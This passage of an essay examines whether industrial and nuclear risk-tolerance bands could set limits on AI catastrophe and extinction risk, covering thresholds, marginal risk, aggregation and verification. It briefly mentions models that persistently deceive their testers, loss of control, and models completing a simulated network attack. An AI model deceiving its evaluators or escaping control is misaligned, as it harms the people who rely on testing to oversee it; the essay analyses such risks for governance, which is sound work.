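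Most of the thresholds Raman and colleagues recommend describe an ability or an outcome. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to an attacker than the internet, scientific papers and technical manuals. Another threshold covers models that can persistently deceive their testers. None of the main recommendations specifies a probability of death. Their example of how a company might add numbers uses "x%" and "y%" as placeholders.

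They left out probabilities because they did not think anyone could reliably estimate a beginner's chance of obtaining the materials for a weapon. A beginner's knowledge of weapons might be tolerable if that chance were almost zero, but without a reliable estimate, they set the threshold earlier, at the knowledge itself. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the ability of a human expert, because the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards. Under HSE's scheme, by contrast, a plant full of poisonous gas can be tolerable if a release is rare enough.

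Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. HSE takes nearly the same position but allows exceptions for exceptional reasons. However, they apply "intolerable" to different harms. Raman and colleagues' Berkeley thresholds also cover discrimination and the loss of so many jobs that large groups become destitute. A limit on the yearly chance of being killed does not cover either, so even a well-chosen number from the band could replace only part of their list.

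### Current practice

AI developers still rely mainly on capability thresholds, according to an April 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues. Under the companies' 2025 policies, reaching some of Meta's thresholds would stop a release or further development, while reaching Anthropic's or OpenAI's would trigger stronger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such thresholds mostly show that a harm is possible and often don't account for how likely it is.

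Many developers also judge marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to a chosen baseline. The regulators' figures for chemical plants are similarly marginal, because they cover only the risk that the plant adds. But the baseline there is having no plant, whereas an AI developer may use its own previous model or a competitor's. To take an invented figure, if each new model may add up to 10 per cent to the risk from the one before, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6 without any of them breaking the rule. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk could grow unnoticed in this way, and Raman and colleagues call such comparisons a "slippery slope" for downloadable models.

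Koessler and colleagues nevertheless prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from sharks.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a regulator's acceptance criteria. Ziosi and colleagues say it requires developers to decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and to leave a safety margin. The margin should allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for users who get around the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often omit this margin.

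The code lets developers express a risk as a level such as "moderate" or "critical", as a position in a matrix of likelihood and impact, or as a range of probabilities together with a range of damage in euros. A developer could therefore satisfy this part of the code without estimating anyone's chance of death.

The review names no AI developer or regulator that has adopted a yearly limit on individual risk. That is good evidence that such limits were not normal practice in April 2026, but a company or government may have adopted one since. The review contrasts AI with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Koessler and colleagues would ideally have regulators set the limits for AI, and Raman and colleagues do not want to leave the task to industry alone. In a survey that Raman and colleagues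 cite, 51 to 78 per cent of experts wanted third parties to set the limits.

To compare itself with the band, a developer would also have to add its risks together. ONR's target covers every accident on a site, but AI companies generally judge weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control separately. Ziosi and colleagues found that company policies often have no rule for total risk, or leave the rule implicit. A model could therefore pass every separate test without anyone knowing its combined risk.

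## What would the band permit if it were applied to AI?

If an AI system had a one in a million chance each year of killing everybody on Earth, each person's risk from it would also be one in a million a year. HSE regards that level of risk from a chemical plant as broadly acceptable. With 8.2 billion people alive, the risk from the AI system comes to 8,200 expected deaths a year. That figure is a long-run average, because all the deaths would happen in a single year.

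| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year | Chance of extinction within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 1 in 100 |

A chemical plant at the same level of individual risk does far less harm because few people live close to it. If 1,000 people live where the risk is one in a million a year, the plant kills one of them every 1,000 years on average. The expected deaths in the first row of the table equal those from 8.2 million such plants.

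The same individual risk can also come from a small chance of extinction or from more frequent, smaller disasters. An AI accident that killed a million people once in about 120 years would give the average person a risk of one in a million a year. So would faulty medical advice that killed 8,200 people every year, one at a time.

Accidents that lawmakers already call catastrophic would barely raise the average person's risk. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion of damage, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). If one AI accident killed 50 people every year, the average person's annual risk would be one in 164 million. The world could have 164 such accidents a year before that average reached one in a million, although people in likely target cities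 would face a higher risk.

### A collider that met the standard

Physicists faced a version of this problem around 2000, when the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States was preparing a new particle collider. Some people feared it might create a hypothetical particle, a "killer strangelet", that would convert the Earth into strange matter. Theory strongly suggested this was impossible. As a further check, two groups worked out how large the risk could be, given that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Moon or the stars.

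The first group's weakest result was that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's planned ten years was no more than about one in 100,000. That is one in a million a year, the bottom of the common band. The second group's main result was 500 times lower, at 2 in 100 million over ten years.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied these figures by the world's population, then about 6 billion. The first allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths and the second up to 120. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people, so even the second figure was not reassuring by itself. The first group had said that results like its weakest one left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew this after Kent objected.

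These were upper bounds on the risk, and the true risk may well have been zero. But a regulator applying only the common band would have had no reason to ask for a tighter bound than the weakest one.

### Stretching the criteria for large accidents

Another approach is to extend the F-N lines for industrial accidents to the whole world population. HSE's one published point is 50 deaths once in 5,000 years. The world's population is about 164 million times that number of deaths, so a line through that point with an assumed slope of −1 would permit extinction once in about 820 billion years. The Dutch line starts from 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and has a slope of −2, so it would permit extinction once in about 10²³ years.

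The table adds the Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for dams, which stays level beyond 1,000 deaths, and two figures that Kent derived from British radiation policy.

| Starting point | Yearly chance of extinction it would permit |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Reclamation, kept level | 1 in 10⁶ (a million) |
| HSE's point, slope −1 | about 1 in 10¹² |
| Kent, people now alive | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
| Kent, future generations included | 1 in 10²² |
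| Dutch line, slope −2 | about 1 in 10²³ |

Hong Kong's rule, read literally, would permit no chance at all, because its line stops at 1,000 deaths.

HSE chose its point for industrial accidents, and Dutch officials use their line when deciding on permits for single plants. Neither criterion was designed for extinction. The British and Dutch lines differ by a factor of 100 at 10 deaths, 10,000 at 1,000 deaths and about 80 billion at the death of the whole population. Almost all of that last gap comes from extending the two slopes far beyond any accident that regulators had in mind, so it would be a mistake to quote either result as the British or Dutch limit on extinction.

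Kent started instead from the rules for disposing of radioactive waste, which limited some dangerous events to one in a million a year. He assumed that such an event would typically kill about five people. If a death in a global catastrophe matters at least as much as any other, the limit for an event that would kill 6 billion people should be about a billion times stricter, or one in 10¹⁵ a year. But if he had assumed 500 deaths instead of five, his limit would have been a hundred times looser. The radiation rules protected the people most at risk, so he had to assume a number of deaths to apply them to the whole world.

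### What a chemical plant has that AI lacks

Planning limits around chemical plants are strict partly because keeping houses at a distance is usually a cheap way to protect people. That reason doesn't apply to an AI system that might kill everyone, because nobody can move away from it. An equally strict limit for AI therefore needs another justification, such as the number of people at risk.

AI systems also have no clear equivalent of the site fence. Ziosi and colleagues point out that customers adapt the same model for many purposes, so a user can become a producer. They add that there is no standard way to list everything that depends on a model. If an attacker modifies a downloaded model and connects it to other software, a regulator must decide whether to attribute the resulting risk to the original developer's model, the attacker's version or both.

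A yearly limit suits a plant that runs in much the same way for decades. The danger from AI might be concentrated in a few decisions, such as the first time a company trains a system far more capable than people. Suppose that decision carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction and there was no risk afterwards. The risk in that year would be a hundred times a yearly limit of one in ten thousand, but averaged over a century it would just meet the limit.

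Slow harms create the opposite problem. Koessler and colleagues suggest that counting harm over 12 months would fit a company's business cycle, but a terrorist might need several years to build a biological weapon with a model's help, and the resulting deaths would then fall outside that period.

### Per model, per developer or worldwide

Suppose ten AI developers each have five models in use, and every model's risk is separate. The same limit then permits very different levels of total risk depending on what it applies to.

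| The limit applies to | Total yearly risk if the limit is 1 in 1 million | Total yearly risk if the limit is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of extinction in a century at the looser limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI worldwide | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Each developer | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| Each model | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | 39% |

If the limit applied to each model, a company could also double the risk it is allowed by splitting one product into two. The totals would be lower if the models shared a weakness. If all ten developers used the same training method and the only danger was that the method failed, they would fail together or not at all, so ten developers might be little more dangerous than one.

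Regulators can set a separate risk limit for each chemical plant because few people live near more than a handful of them. But everyone is exposed to the extinction risk from every AI developer, so a limit on each developer caps a person's total risk only if the number of developers is also limited.

Only a worldwide limit, therefore, keeps the meaning of individual risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk tolerance in roughly this way, as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. But a worldwide limit is hard to divide among developers. If the limit were one in a million a year, ten developers could have one in 10 million each, but an eleventh would need a share from the others, and no international body has the power to make them give it up.

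Developers already accept that their risks are connected. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind saying that its precautions will protect society only if other organisations take similar ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company may count the risk from competitors' future models as background risk, each company can justify recklessness by predicting that the others will be reckless too.

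### Future generations

Individual risk leaves out people who would never be born. Kent roughly estimated that there would be 10¹⁷ future lives if 10 billion people were alive at any time for the next billion years and each lived for 100 years. That is ten million future lives for each person in the present population, which he rounded to 10 billion. Counting future lives equally with present ones made his limit ten million times stricter.

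He acknowledged that this was controversial, because it is unclear who bears the loss if those people never exist. In support, he noted that British radiation policy gave future people at least as much protection as people alive today. But that policy concerns people who will exist anyway and need protection from buried waste. Someone can support it without believing that it is bad for a possible person never to be born.

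Kent suggested that people can tell which view they hold by asking whether it would be far worse for everybody to die than for almost everybody to die, if the survivors could carry on. Those who think it would be far worse will find the common band far too loose for extinction, but even those who don't can object to 8,200 expected deaths a year.

### Benefits

AI might also save lives. Suppose a system prevented a million deaths a year through better medicine but had a one in ten thousand chance each year of causing human extinction. On average, it would save about 180,000 more people a year than it killed, and most people's own risk of death would fall. Under HSE's scheme, the risk would still be intolerable unless there were exceptional reasons to run the system. Opponents could argue that the loss of future generations would outweigh the lives saved, or that doctors could get most of the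 benefit from safer, less capable systems.

When economists weigh growth against the risk of extinction, their answers depend heavily on their assumptions. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the gamble on very powerful AI is worthwhile only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. That risk amounts to 23 million expected deaths, or 28 years of exposure at the top of the band. In another scenario, where the risk keeps growing as people become richer, the gamble is never worthwhile. In a third, even certain extinction is acceptable if it comes at least 196 years later, which evidently means that people born after that count for very little.

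Kent accepted that benefits could justify a risk, but insisted that this was different from calling the risk negligible. At the bottom of the band, a developer whose system has a one in a million yearly chance of causing extinction might be able to argue that the system is worth having. But the developer could not reasonably ask a regulator to stop examining the risk, as HSE usually does with risks of that size.

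### The case for a ceiling

The band is more useful for AI as a ceiling than as a target. HSE would not normally let a chemical plant expose its neighbours to a yearly risk of death above one in ten thousand, even though they are few and could in principle move. An AI system that put everybody at the same risk would affect far more people, give them no escape and endanger future generations. If the risk is too high for a plant's neighbours, it is hard to see why it should be allowed for everyone. This argument doesn't require deciding how much stricter the limit for AI should be.

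Even such a loose ceiling might rule out some AI development. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, compares industrial limits with a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. The essay warns that this is the total for a whole field, not a yearly figure for one project. Spread evenly over 50 years, it would be 1 to 2 in 1,000 a year, or 10 to 20 times the top of the band. The survey recorded opinions, and the experts had no past cases to learn from. But anyone who puts the chance of AI causing extinction in the next 50 years above 0.5 per cent would have to conclude that the industry as a whole would exceed the ceiling.

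The MIRI essay also appeals to Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who reportedly would have stopped if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. This is a poor precedent because Kent found nothing in the scientists' analysis that could have produced such a number, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

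Existing limits could also serve as a shared starting point. Campos and colleagues want developers to justify any significant departure from the risk tolerances of other industries, for example with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. A company that wanted to expose the public to ten times the risk allowed for a nuclear station would then have to say so and give its reasons. Anterola and colleagues argue similarly for common minimum standards, because without them a company with weaker rules pressures its competitors to relax theirs.

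The most serious objection is that a fixed ceiling would forbid an AI system that exceeded it even if the system saved more lives than it endangered. Someone who places enough value on those lives will reject the ceiling. The practice of chemical regulators cannot settle the dispute, because they never had to consider a plant that might greatly reduce everybody's risk of death.

An AI company could also treat the ceiling as a target and announce that it met "the nuclear standard" of one in ten thousand, even though the expected deaths would be 820,000 a year. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers already use the language of established safety standards to support claims that nobody can verify. A regulator could reduce this danger by adding a much stricter limit for accidents that kill many people, as the British and Dutch do for industrial plants.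 It would have to choose that limit from figures that differ by many powers of ten.

### Could a developer show that it complied?

Nobody can currently show whether the risk an AI system poses to an individual is above or below one in a million a year. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as "still in its infancy". Most published work measures what AI models can do, but to calculate risk an analyst also needs to know who would misuse the model, what they would attack, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. Existing risk models tend to cover one kind of danger and often ignore links between events, such as a single failure that disables several safeguards.

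AI companies' policies don't supply the probabilities needed to apply the band. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI no credit on whether its risk tolerance was fully quantified. xAI's policy focused on requests with a "non-trivial" risk of causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but did not say what probability counted as non-trivial. The MIRI essay's author knew of no leading AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions.

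Cyberattacks are among the easier dangers to model, since criminals already carry them out and victims report losses. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm from each type of attack as

number of attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

and compare the total with and without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central figures imply that public access to a highly capable model would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. The uncertainty in the starting figure alone would put the result anywhere from $13 billion to $133 billion. They describe their other inputs, including how far restricted access would reduce the harm, as their own illustrative assumptions. The answer is also in dollars, so it would take further assumptions to turn it into anyone's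 risk of death.

The best direct evidence in their model comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. No AI model released before 2026 completed it. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could be from about 3 to 56 per cent, and even a model that did not succeed in any of ten attempts could have a true success rate of about one in four. Models also do better when they have more computing power. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer would need about 30,000 trials without one, and about 3 million for one in a million. The trials would also have to resemble real use, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

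Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number for biological weapons, and Ziosi and colleagues note that no relevant historical data exist for loss of control. Analysts can still ask experts to place a risk in a broad class. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses classes that each cover a factor of ten, so the common band is only two classes wide. An expert who was wrong by two classes could mistake an intolerable risk for a broadly acceptable one.

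Extinction is harder still, because the analysis may be wrong. In an earlier paper on the collider, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent called even a one in a million chance of error "far from negligible" when ruling out a global catastrophe. Suppose a developer calculates a yearly extinction risk of one in 10¹², which would roughly meet the extended British line. If the calculation has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is one in 100, the overall risk is at least one in 100,000. That is ten times the bottom of the band, and calculating the original figure more precisely would not reduce it.

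Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should model their risks, independent experts should check the models, and regulators should compare the results with preset limits. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine calculated probabilities with firm guarantees about particular failures. A reactor designer can explain what each part does and show that one fault will not disable every safeguard, but AI developers don't yet understand their systems well enough to do the same. Until they do, a regulator could use the band to ask a developer what risk it thinks it is imposing, but could not treat the answer as proof that the system was safe enough.
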